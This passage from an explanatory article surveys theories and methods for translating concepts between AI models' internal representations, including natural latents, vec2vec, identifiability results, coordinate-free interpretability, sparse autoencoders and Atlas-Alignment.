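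Alice models 1,000 tosses as coming from a coin with bias p. Bob uses a recurrent neural network that reads the tosses one at a time and predicts the next, and none of its parts is labelled "bias". After 500 tosses, the network retains only its current activation from the first half, so this activation mediates between the two halves. If Bob's predictions match Alice's, the activation must therefore encode the bias to about the precision that 500 tosses allow. For example, an agent who starts by considering every bias equally likely should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 301/502 (about 0.60) if 300 of the 500 tosses were heads, and at 201/502 (about 0.40) if 200 were. The network needs different activations to make these two predictions correctly.

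*Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes the same point about a die and adds a converse for interpretability researchers. Suppose we find activations that we can estimate from either of two runs of rolls. The die's bias must then include nearly everything these activations represent, though they might represent only part of the bias, such as how often the die shows a 1 or a 2.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example in which a coin is tossed in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely at the start. Their Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which in effect records whether heads or tails was in the majority. The uncertainty about Λ′ is 1 bit before any tosses and 0.058 bits for someone who has seen only the second batch. Nearly all of that remaining uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which either majority is plausible. Since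 the mediation error is zero, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

Alice and Bob can both be sure which way a clearly biased coin leans, but further tossing never makes the exact bias fully redundant. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a post from July 2026, points out that a second run of equal length doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate, which is worth half a bit of information about the bias no matter how long the runs are.

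### How much error the guarantee can bear

A small amount of noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) considers a random bit and a perfect copy of it, for which the shared bit is a natural latent. If the copy is replaced with a fresh random bit 1 per cent of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but we can no longer compute anything informative with certainty from either one alone. Since almost everything we observe is noisy, the theory has to rely on approximate natural latents.

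*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how good these can be. Imagine two cameras in opposite corners of a room with an elephant in it, and a concept Λ meant to capture what both of them show. For each camera there is a remainder, the information about Λ that only the other camera could add. The two remainders, r₁ and r₂, obey a simple rule, in which I stands for the number of bits that one thing reveals about another:

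r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + ε_med

The first two terms on the right give the information that Λ carries beyond what the views share, and the last is the agreement between the views that Λ leaves unexplained. If the views are normally distributed with correlation ρ, a concept that explains all their agreement leaves an average remainder of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits per view. This minimum rises towards half a bit as the views become more alike, but drops to zero only when they are identical. The remainder can be much smaller if the concept doesn't have to explain all the agreement. In one case, leaving 7 per cent of the agreement unexplained reduces the remainder by 40 per cent.

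If this applies to people and AI systems, their versions of a concept would nearly always differ a little. Half a bit is minor for a concept that carries many bits, but it could matter a lot for a simple distinction such as safe or unsafe. Nobody has calculated the remainders for concepts like these.

A larger problem comes from the assumption that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample. A channel transmits a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is a copy of the input, so her natural latent is the whole message. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise, so his latent is empty because there is nothing for it to explain. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them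 to accept the other's theory. Their predictions are therefore only about 50 bits apart by the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their latents differ by a million bits.

One can object that Alice and Bob are not really close, since they expect quite different outputs. A reader of the post added that small amounts of evidence often should change our concepts, as when one clever experiment decides between two theories of the brain. But the counterexample does rule out the general result that the theory needs. Another reader, commenting on the forum version of *Natural Latents*, worked out that such a result would have a strong implication for a superintelligence that predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do. There would have to be an approximate mapping between its concepts and theirs for that part. The reply was that the theorems do not always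 hold when agreement is only approximate, although a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program, does.

### Proposed uses of vec2vec

Unlike the theorem, which concerns idealised agents, vec2vec works on real models. Jha and colleagues linked its success to a "universal semantic structure", and in 2025 readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, discussed what this could do for interpretability. They suggested that it might explain why jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, often work on several models. It might also help to extend the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output, or to find features in one model that researchers had already identified in another. The most ambitious suggestion was to translate between a model's internal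 space and a space of meanings inherent in human language.

Blee-Goldman asked in *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform* whether AI systems could have fundamentally alien concepts. One reply was that vec2vec arguably means even aliens don't have such concepts. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the models Jha and colleagues compared had all learned from human writing. The translation could also have worked even if nobody could interpret the space the models share.

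One reader also proposed a test for concepts that model A has and model B lacks. We translate an activation from A to B and back, then compare the result with the same activation mapped from A into the shared space and directly back to A. In vec2vec's notation, this compares F₂(F₁(x)) with R₁(x). Suppose A distinguishes two kinds of heart murmur. If the distinction remains after mapping through the shared space alone but is lost after translation through B, B may not make that distinction.

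This round-trip test would be useful, but its results would be hard to interpret. A distinction might disappear only because the translator is poor, as it was for medical records translated from GTE to E5, and the test would wrongly count it as one that B lacks. The test could also miss a real gap. The cycle-consistency loss trains the translator to bring every embedding back unchanged, so the translator could learn to store A's distinction in small details of B's embedding that carry no meaning in B's space. And if the test did find a real difference, the result would be a direction in A's space, and someone would still have to compare texts along that direction and notice that they were about heart murmurs.

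Another reader doubted that vec2vec had matched embeddings by meaning. Embeddings also carry non-semantic signals, such as how often each word occurs, and these could help a lot in matching two models' embeddings. As a harder test, the reader suggested training embedding models in different languages and checking whether highly metaphorical sentences still matched. Another option was to train them on different formulations of the same mathematics, such as the matrix and wave versions of quantum mechanics, and check whether equivalent theorems matched. If they did, word frequencies would be a much less likely explanation.

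### From a guarantee to a usable map

When its conditions hold, the translation theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, which means only that Bob's contains enough information to work out Alice's. Bob's latent could be a complete record of the first 500 tosses, since the raw data always mediates. The estimated bias is a function of that record, even though Bob hasn't calculated it. Similarly, a layer that only preserved the pixels of a photograph would contain the information that the photograph showed a bicycle.

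Wentworth and Lorell answer that real systems have limited capacity. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts of the data, so a system that has to pass information through a narrow channel would benefit from keeping it and discarding the rest. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from either part alone, so a system that can't rely on any single input would benefit from tracking it. These are plausible reasons to expect networks and people to represent natural latents explicitly, but they are not part of the proof, and how strongly they apply to a particular network is an empirical question.

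It may also be hard to find anything in a network that mediates. Bob's recurrent network had to compress the first 500 tosses into one activation. A transformer can use every earlier token when it predicts the next one, so no single activation has to carry everything that the first half of a text implies about the second. We can't inspect people's latents at all. In the discussion under *Natural Latents*, one of the two researchers warned that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused". The two researchers want to complete the theory before applying it.

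*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to construct a natural latent that comes within a known margin of the best possible one for a given probability distribution, so a poor result rules out a much better one. We draw a new value at random for each part of the data, given the other parts. For the coin, we would draw a new first half that fits the old second half, and a new second half that fits the old first half. The result is 1,000 new tosses with about the same proportion of heads as the old ones and nothing else in common with them. This procedure supplies the variable that the theorem leaves unspecified, provided that we know the distribution and have divided the data into suitable parts. But a person looking at the new tosses would still have to realise that they preserve the coin's bias.

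Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this gap. If two agents attach words to natural latents, the theorem ensures that the words are translatable in principle, but the agents still have to work out which word goes with which latent, and which parts of the world each latent is defined over. The theorem also leaves the form of the latent open. Alice might store the bias as p and Bob as the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which the theorem treats as equivalent. *The Plan* concedes that natural latents reveal much about which information a system must pass on, but much less about how to represent it.

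Everyday concepts will probably each need several latents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents natural latents as building blocks for concepts such as cars, trees and rolling. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) starts with many small latents, each shared by a particular group of observations. As *Elementary Condensation* summarises it, any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it.

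Some human concepts may not fit the theory. A reader of *The Plan* argued that love, humour and probably consciousness depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different design might have no use for them. Another reader, commenting on *Natural Latents*, observed that people often care about things that ordinary sensor data comes nowhere near determining, and redundancy fails in those cases. The hypothesis allows for exceptions because it covers only most human concepts, but the exceptions could be the concepts that matter most to someone who hopes to find human values inside an AI.

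The common worry that AI systems learn from data people never see is less serious for the theorem. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* replies that the two agents can learn from different sources and disagree about much else, as long as they agree about the two parts of the world in question. An AI that also learns from satellite data could still share our concept of a coin's bias.

Wentworth's programme includes comparing networks directly. *The Plan* proposes to train networks of several designs on images or video of physical systems, look for regularities in how they represent the data, and use those regularities to discover which abstractions are natural. Ideally, researchers would learn how networks represent structure before knowing what the structure is. At the end of 2025, Wentworth described this side of the problem as much less understood than the side that deals with physical systems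 such as gases.

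## The view that translation leaves meaning undetermined

The translation theorem leaves open the form in which Alice and Bob store what they share. A second view of translation starts from this point and holds that even a perfect translation between two networks isn't enough to determine which components of their activations carry meaning, let alone what those components mean.

### A translator that works for any axes

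Suppose network A represents each object by its size and brightness, and network B represents it by the same vector rotated 90 degrees. If A's activation for an object is (2, 1), B's is (−1, 2). B's first number is minus the brightness and its second is the size, so the translator T(s, b) = (−b, s) is exact for every object.

We can also describe A's activations along two mixed axes, u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2. The activation for the same object is then about (2.12, 0.71), and the adjusted translator T′(u, v) = ((v − u)/√2, (u + v)/√2) still returns (−1, 2). The translation error is zero either way, so we can't use it to determine whether A's meaningful components are size and brightness or the two mixtures.

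A second object, with size 2 and brightness 3, shows why the choice matters. On the original axes, A's activations for the two objects are (2, 1) and (2, 3), which differ in one component. On the mixed axes, they are (2.12, 0.71) and (3.54, −0.71), which differ in both. Anyone looking at the objects would find the first description more natural, because the objects are the same size. But the translators' accuracy gives no reason to prefer that description, because both are exact for the second object too.

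The same trick works for any pair of networks. If T translates A's activation f_A(x) into B's, and M is any invertible matrix, we can replace f_A(x) with M f_A(x) and T with TM⁻¹. Since

TM⁻¹(M f_A(x)) = T f_A(x),

the new translator gives the same output as the old one for every input, and so has the same error, even if the original translation was imperfect. More data can't settle the matter, and neither can translations into a hundred further networks, because we can adjust each of them in the same way. Vec2vec's extra losses don't help either. Rotating A's axes leaves all lengths and inner products unchanged, and the adapters and discriminators can undo the rotation. (A similar relabelling proof applies to natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back.)

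The argument shows only that the translation error contains no evidence about whether A has special axes. A could still have them. If it applies ReLU to its activations, for example, its own axes may well be special, and we could find that out by examining A.

### What equal predictions determine

Training might leave less freedom than this, since two networks that learn to make the same predictions may have to represent their inputs the same way. Statisticians call a representation identifiable up to a transformation if the data determine everything about it except that transformation.

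A language model's last step computes the probability of each possible next token y after a text x as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)),

where f(x) is the model's final activation and g(y) is a vector that it stores for the token. The probabilities depend only on inner products, so we can change the axes of f if we also change those of g. In the example above, suppose the token "large" has the vector (1, 0). Its score for the first object is 2. On the mixed axes the token's vector becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the score is still 2.

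In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved a converse. If two models of equal width always give the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then an invertible linear map converts one model's final activations into the other's. This property is called linear identifiability. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) removed the conditions on width and variety and proved that two next-token predictors have equal output distributions exactly when a linear map connects the parts of their activations that affect the output. The other parts can differ in any way. If every token's vector has the same third entry, for instance, the third number in the activation raises all the scores equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. That number could be zero in one model and a complicated nonlinear function of the text in another.

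This is encouraging for translation, because a single matrix can translate between the final layers of any two models whose predictions agree completely. But it doesn't help us choose axes, since any invertible matrix is allowed. Such a matrix can stretch and shear as well as rotate, so equal predictions don't even determine the angles between directions. The near-rotations that Dar found between text embeddings are more regular than the theorem requires.

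The theorem also assumes that the two models have the same vocabulary and exactly the same output probabilities, which separately trained models never do. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, describe a finding by Nielsen and colleagues that even when two models' predictions are close by the usual measure of closeness, Kullback–Leibler divergence, their final activations may not be similar. Alice and Bob's noisy channel was a similar case.

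Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If training determines a network's outputs, it also determines the activations at an earlier layer up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, within some tolerance. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the tolerance is proportional to √(2L + L²). A distortion of 1 per cent makes the square root 0.14, and a distortion of 10 per cent makes it 0.46, so the guarantee weakens quickly as distortion grows. The distortion is also difficult to measure in practice.

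They distinguish two kinds of success that researchers often treat as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training produces the same one, and structurally identifiable if it matches the hidden factors that produced the data. If a network learned the same mixtures of two hidden factors, such as size and brightness, in every training run, its representation would be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

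### What matched views determine

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph, by predicting its representation of one observation from its representation of the other. In October 2026 Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published a proof that, under certain conditions, JEPAs converge on a shared representation up to a rotation. A month later Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, worked out what such pairs can determine.

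In Li's idealised setting, a network with k dimensions learns the k patterns in one view that can best be predicted from another. Suppose captions of the same photograph nearly always agree about the main object, usually agree about its colour and rarely agree about the weather. If each of these takes up one dimension, a two-dimensional network would represent the object and its colour. The caption pairs would determine this subspace, but any rotation of the axes within it would do equally well in training.

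Even the subspace is determined only if there is a spectral gap, meaning that the last pattern included is strictly more predictable than the first left out. There is usually no gap if every view reveals the complete state of the scene, because every pattern is then perfectly predictable and training doesn't favour any of them. Li calculates that with 60 possible states and eight dimensions, the equally good solutions form a 436-dimensional set, and rotating a single solution produces only a 28-dimensional part of it. Two networks could therefore both be optimal and have nothing in common, however we rotated them. So the proof's conclusion doesn't apply in the case that seems most favourable, although Li's analysis doesn't cover the nonlinear networks that people actually train.

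We can also use matched pairs to align two networks after training. If their k-dimensional representations differ by a rotation, k sufficiently different pairs are enough to find it. But every pair still matches if we then rotate both networks' axes together. We can therefore learn from the pairs how one network's axes relate to the other's, but not how either set relates to the world.

### What survives every change of coordinates

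If the choice of axes is arbitrary, one response is to assign meaning only to structure that doesn't depend on that choice. Wentworth tried to list all such structure in *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, allowing any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at each layer, including changes that bend the space.

Suppose a layer takes in 512 numbers, summarizes them in 22 numbers, and computes 512 new numbers from that summary. The summary exists whichever coordinates we use. We can detect it from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output, because it will have rank 22. Changing coordinates multiplies the Jacobian on each side by an invertible matrix. Such changes can turn it into any other matrix of the same size and rank, so the rank is the only thing about the layer's behaviour near a given point that doesn't depend on the choice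 of coordinates.

Relabelling preserves more if we consider the layer as a whole. Wentworth's example is a function on the numbers 1 to 5 that produces only two different outputs. It might send three of the numbers to one output and two to the other, or four to one and one to the other. Relabelling the inputs and outputs can't turn one of these functions into the other. For continuous activations, the size of the set of inputs that produce a given output no longer matters, since we can stretch a short line into a long one, but the set's topology does. It might be a line, a circle or a knot, for example.

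This is much less than interpretability researchers want. Wentworth guessed that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability, and topology for a small part of the rest. Sparsity is lost entirely, because we can always find coordinates in which a layer's calculations are sparse. The surviving structure still needs an interpretation, since a circle in a network's activations could represent hues or months of the year.

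Wentworth therefore looked for a reason to rule out some coordinates. One option was to use structure in the data, such as which pixels are next to each other, but this would bring in knowledge that comes from us rather than from the network. Wentworth preferred to rule out coordinates that change drastically when we slightly alter the network's parameters, because an interpretation that depended on them would be fragile.

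### When the correspondence itself is ambiguous

So far we have assumed that the translation is correct. But without matched inputs, a translation can have no measurable error and still match the wrong states.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, consider two systems that respond to the same N stimuli. We know how dissimilar each system's responses are to one another, but not which response in one system corresponds to which in the other. We therefore look for the pairing π that minimises

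Σᵢⱼ (D¹ᵢⱼ − D²_π(i)π(j))²,

where D¹ and D² list the dissimilarities in each system. Suppose there is a relabelling of the stimuli that leaves every entry of D¹ unchanged. Applying it before π only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the new pairing has exactly the same error as the old one. The data can't distinguish between them, no matter how accurately we measure or how long we search.

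One example is a set of nine bright hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel. In one standard geometric model of colour, moving every hue one step around the wheel changes none of the distances between them, so matching each hue to its neighbour fits as well as matching it to itself. Xu and Kanan gave the matching algorithm 64 times as many attempts on simulated data of this kind, and its average error hardly changed. With nine irregularly placed points, it found the correct matching every time. Adding more hues around the same circle made no difference, even with 72 hues. Varying the colours' saturation and brightness helped because it broke the symmetry.

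They also tested this on 93 representations from 12 vision models. They split the units of each representation in half and tried to match one half's responses to the other's. With the nine evenly spaced hues, 75 per cent of the matches were badly wrong. This fell to 2 per cent with nine colours they chose to avoid symmetries, without consulting the models.

None of the models represented the evenly spaced hues perfectly symmetrically, so most of these failures came from near-symmetry, which a better search or more precise data might in principle overcome. People's judgements of colour similarity aren't symmetrical either, and on those data a longer search raised the rate of perfect matches from 62 to 100 per cent. Exact symmetry is mainly a problem with sets that experimenters have made regular, such as evenly spaced musical tones. A sample of 200 everyday objects showed no sign of it. Large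 collections of text are probably irregular too, as vec2vec requires.

### Davidson's distinction between translation and interpretation

Even if we broke every symmetry and found the correct pairing, we might know that A's fourth state corresponds to B's seventh without knowing that both represent green.

The philosopher Donald Davidson made the same point about languages in the 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation". A person can know that the German sentence "Es regnet" translates the French "Il pleut" without knowing what either means. A French speaker will learn what the German sentence means, but only because they already understand the French one. Translation only relates one language to another, so it falls short of interpretation, which gives the meanings of a language's sentences.

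Davidson proposed that an interpretation should state the conditions under which each sentence is true. For example, an interpretation of German would state that "Es regnet" is true when spoken if and only if it is raining near the speaker at the time. We can test this by observing when German speakers accept the sentence.

Davidson built on Quine's idea of a translator who must learn an unknown language only by observing how its speakers behave and what happens around them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine concluded that no translation could be uniquely correct. Evenly spaced hues pose a problem of this kind because several pairings fit the evidence equally well. Davidson's point would hold even if there were only one correct translation.

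For a network, the counterpart of Davidson's truth conditions would be a statement such as "the first component is large if and only if the object is large". Researchers are better placed to test such a statement than Davidson's interpreter, because they can give the network any input and edit its activations. But testing it requires them to look at the objects, and they need only one of the networks.

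### Properties that all equivalent models share

Although the choice of axes is arbitrary, some useful facts don't depend on it. For example, we can read an object's size from network A with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's activations. The weights are (1, 0) on the original axes and (0.71, 0.71) on the mixed axes, but both probes give a size of 2 for the first object.

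Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for language models. Take a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if we can calculate its activation for the text followed by the question, as far as it affects the answer, from its activation for the text alone:

f(s followed by q) = A_q f(s) + a_q

Here A_q and a_q depend on the question but not on the text. When this property holds, a linear probe on f(s) can predict how the model would answer. Marconato and colleagues show that either all models with the same output distribution have the property or none do, as long as it concerns only the parts of the activations that affect the output. So if we find such a probe for English in one of these models, one also exists in all the others.

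However, somebody had to think of asking about English. Network A has a linear probe for size plus brightness as well as one for size. The definitions in *All or None* apply to any strings of characters, including random ones like "1fv0sywi", so a linear property doesn't have to correspond to anything a person would recognise. The theorem ensures that an answer carries over from one model to another, but people still have to choose which properties to ask about.

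Models also have more in common than the theorem guarantees. In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that equivalent models must share this pattern only within the part of the space that affects the output. Yet researchers see it when they plot the whole vectors, even though arbitrary differences in the rest of the space could easily have hidden it. The vectors may happen to span the whole space, leaving no part of it free to vary. Alternatively, the architecture or the training algorithm may make some of the equivalent models more likely than others, in which case it would provide evidence about axes that the identifiability theorems leave out.

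### A theorem about human-interpretable concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect activations to concepts more directly. They assume that human-interpretable concepts are hidden variables with a limited number of values, and that these variables generate both a text x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

Each c is one combination of values for all the concepts. With two concepts, language (English or French) and sentiment (positive or negative), there are four combinations. The theorem is that a model trained to predict the next token will have final activations of approximately the form

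f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The square brackets list the log-probability of each combination, given the text. The model's activation is therefore a linear transformation of what the text implies about the concepts, plus a constant.

The result holds only if the model predicts perfectly and its token vectors are varied enough to span the space. The text and the next token together must also almost determine the concepts. The tokens used in the proof must have similar implications for the concepts, and switching from one to another must hardly change what the text implies. Liu and colleagues regard these conditions as mild, and report that experiments on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families agree with the theory.

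If the conditions hold, the theorem explains why linear probes for concepts such as language so often work. It doesn't identify which variables are human-interpretable, because the proof doesn't depend on the hidden variables having that property. We could replace sentiment with a contrived variable that is true for positive English texts and negative French ones, and false for the others. Together with language, this variable distinguishes the same four kinds of text, with the same probabilities, so the theorem holds just as well for it as for sentiment.

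The matrix A is also unknown, and it can lose information. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, but a language model's activation usually contains only thousands of numbers. To find a direction for sentiment, researchers still need texts that a person has labelled as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues in effect accept this by proposing to judge sparse autoencoders, which work without labels, by how close they come to probes trained with labels.

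### Assumptions that could determine the axes

We may be able to find the right axes if we assume something about the hidden variables, such as that they are independent. Suppose size and brightness are each either 1 or −1, and knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. The possible activations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on the original axes, and (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41) on the mixed axes. The mixed components are not independent, since one is always zero when the other isn't. Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for axes that make the components as independent as possible, would therefore recover the size and brightness axes.

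Nelson and colleagues prove that independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the freedom that training leaves, even when repeated training runs agree only approximately. ICA can't determine the order of the components or their signs, and it fails if the variables are normally distributed, because rotating independent normal variables of equal variance doesn't change their joint distribution. Li says we could also run ICA on two networks separately and match their components by the shapes of their distributions, without any matched inputs. This worked perfectly in a small simulation, but did no better than chance when all the components had the same shape.

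SAEs assume sparsity, which favors a different pair of axes in this example. Every object has two active components on the original axes but only one on the mixed axes, so a method that looks for sparse components would choose the mixed axes. Either assumption can single out a pair of axes, but which pair is meaningful depends on what the world is like, and we can't determine that from the activations alone.

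In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) identify conditions under which a network trained to classify its inputs recovers individual variables rather than mixtures. In one case, the hidden variables are non-negative and usually small, there is exactly one neuron per variable, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. Every optimal network then gives each variable its own neuron. The example above shows part of the reason. The object with size 2 and brightness 3 has a mixed component of −0.71, which a layer ending in ReLU could not produce. A mixture such as s + b is never negative, but it would require larger activations than necessary.

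The second case is closer to how researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The network has too few dimensions to give every variable its own neuron, but only a few variables are active at once. If every sparse combination of variables produces a different activation, a method that looks for sparse components can recover every variable, up to order and scale. But if the network is too narrow to hold everything that matters for its task, the best solution is generally nonlinear, and recovery is no longer guaranteed. Whether sparsity determines the axes of real networks is an empirical question.

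A network's architecture might also determine its axes without any assumption about the data. A reader of *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* pointed out that the behaviour of a ReLU network usually determines its neurons, except for their order and scale. The exceptions are networks that a smaller one could replace. Trained networks may be close to such exceptions, since we can often remove many of their parameters without much effect. Proving that a neuron's axis is special also doesn't make the neuron easier to interpret if it has several unrelated meanings.

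### What causal tests can add

Interventions provide evidence that we don't get from translation errors. If increasing network A's activation along (1, 0) changes its judgements of size but not of brightness, we have good reason to treat that direction as a unit. Increasing the activation along a mixed axis would change both judgements.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should use such tests but often claim more than the results support. If a pattern of activation predicts when a model will refuse a request, this shows only that we can detect refusal from the activations. If changing the pattern makes the model refuse more often, this shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts we tried. It doesn't show that we have found the only mechanism, or that the result holds for new kinds of prompt.

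The available interventions also limit what we can learn. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in our examples, we can't tell which of them a component represents. One remedy is a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if they always vary together.

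Causal tests can therefore rule out many choices of axes that translation leaves open. But a person must still choose the contrasts and recognise what has changed. In the size and brightness example, we could interpret the intervention only because we already understood the network's outputs as judgements of size.

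## The view that one interpreted network can explain the others

If translation can't identify which components carry meaning, researchers could study one network closely, choose its components and label them. They would then use translations to find what corresponds to those components in other networks, so both the axes and the labels would come from the first network. The appeal is mainly practical. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), labelling its features and checking the labels takes a lot of compute and effort, and researchers currently repeat the work for each new model, often for each layer.

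### Carrying a concept between two simple models

The participants in the 2022 research sprint hoped to work up from simple models to complex ones, and they began with a toy world. Two blue circles and a red one move along a row of ten cells. The red circle always moves right, and the blue ones bounce off the edges. The participants described this world with two models. The first tracks objects with three numbers, which give the position of the blue circles, the position of the red one, and the direction the blue ones are moving (1 for right, −1 for left). Its state might be (2, 4, 1). The second tracks cells and gives each of the ten a code from 0 to 5, so its state might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0).

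In the object model, the third number is the direction of the blue circles. No single number in the cell model contains the direction, but it can be worked out from the cells' codes. It is 1 if any cell has the code 4 or 5, and −1 if any has the code 2 or 3. We could find this rule automatically by running both models on the same sequences and training a decision tree to predict the object model's direction from the cell model's state.

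In general, let l₁(o) and l₂(o) be the states of the two models after observations o, and let c₁ be the function that reads the concept from the first model. We want a function c₂ that gives the same answer from the second model, so that c₂(l₂(o)) = c₁(l₁(o)) for every o. If l₂ is invertible, the solution is

c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z))).

This recovers the observations that led to the state z, computes the first model's state for them, and reads the concept from that.

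Invertibility is a strong assumption, as the sprint's participants acknowledged, because it means that the second model never discards any information. The formula only requires that any two inputs with the same state in the second model also have the same value of the concept. If the cell model recorded only colours, for example, its state could be the same whether the blue circles were moving left or right, and no c₂ could be correct for both. Full invertibility also makes success too easy, since every concept then has a c₂, including concepts that the second model never uses.

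The participants then trained two variational autoencoders on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The smaller network usually used five of the 20 numbers available for compressing an image, and the larger one used ten. To find a direction for shoe height, they whitened out a picture of a shoe, made a copy with two more white pixels on top, and took the difference between each network's activations for the two pictures. In the smaller network, moving an ordinary shoe's activation along this direction made the shoe taller, at least roughly. In the larger network, it also made the shoe brighter. They tried to separate height from brightness by finding a direction for brightness and then one perpendicular to it, but this didn't work. Moving along the brightness direction also made the shoe taller.

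Their method may be partly to blame, since adding white pixels makes the shoe taller but also brightens the picture. But the same two pictures gave a fairly clean direction in one network and a mixed one in the other. This is only a small test, but it suggests that a concept found in a simple network won't always lead to a clean counterpart in a larger one.

### Borrowing labels from CLIP

CLIP links images to language because its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures, so that a photograph and its description have similar embeddings. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) extended this link to vision networks trained without text. They ran ImageNet photographs through such a network and through CLIP's image encoder, then used least squares to fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant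 shift) from that network's activations to CLIP's.

To search the network's activations for "red food", they put the phrase into templates such as "a photo of …" and averaged CLIP's embeddings of the resulting phrases. They then ranked photographs by the cosine similarity of their translated activations to this average. Photographs of American lobsters ranked high, with the uncooked lobsters below the cooked ones.

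The translated networks could also sort pictures into categories that nobody had trained them to recognise. They were sometimes more accurate than CLIP, especially on colours, even though the version of CLIP used was about three times their size. When Moayeri and colleagues used the method to detect attributes of objects, a picture with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80 per cent of the time. They also reversed the process, producing captions from the vectors that three ImageNet classifiers use to represent their classes. People judged that the caption described the right class in over 92 per cent of cases. However, these vectors are easy to put into words because each one represents a class that people had already named.

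Vision researchers still use this map. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to the features that matter most to a classifier's decision and compares the result with candidate descriptions that language models write for each image. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of its space. Even a correct description may therefore be some distance from its image, and a similarity score means little until we compare it with the scores of other descriptions. This comparison always ranks one description highest, even if none of them is right.

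### Atlas-Alignment

For language models, *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a labelled SAE in place of CLIP. The labelled network is Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with a published SAE that splits its layer 20 activations into about 16,000 features. Automated methods had already labelled each feature, and Puri and colleagues call this labelled space a Concept Atlas. In most of their tests, they use it to label MLP neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B.

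The method runs the same 500,000 sentences through both models. For each sentence, it keeps only the highest value each feature or neuron reaches on any token. This gives matrices A_c for the atlas and A_s for Llama, each with one row per sentence. The method then scales every row to length 1 and uses orthogonal Procrustes to find the matrix T, with TTᵀ = I, that brings A_cTᵀ as close as possible to A_s.

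Row k of T then describes neuron k as a weighted combination of atlas features. Keeping only the highest value avoids the problem that Gemma and Llama divide text into different tokens, but it discards where in the text each response occurred. If two neurons respond to different words that always occur in the same sentences, T doesn't distinguish between them.

A user searches for a concept by writing a query q, a list with a 1 for each relevant atlas feature and a 0 for every other. The user can choose these features by reading the labels or by having an embedding model find the labels closest to a phrase. Alternatively, the user can run example sentences through Gemma and use the average activations of the atlas features as q. Neuron k's score s_k is the cosine similarity between q and row k of T. For the atlas feature "Chess-related terminology and figures", one high-scoring neuron in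 Llama was most active on commentary about moves such as Bxh7+, and another on a passage about the chess program Houdini 3.

The list of scores, s, also serves as a steering vector:

a′ = (a + λs) · ‖a‖ / ‖a + λs‖

This pushes Llama's activation a towards the concept with strength λ, then rescales the activation to its original length. Steering with a single atlas feature often made Llama repeat itself endlessly, so Puri and colleagues combined several related ones. Steering with four features for dogs and cats changed a joke about a scarecrow into one about a cat who joins a band as a "purr-cussionist".

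### How well the atlas works

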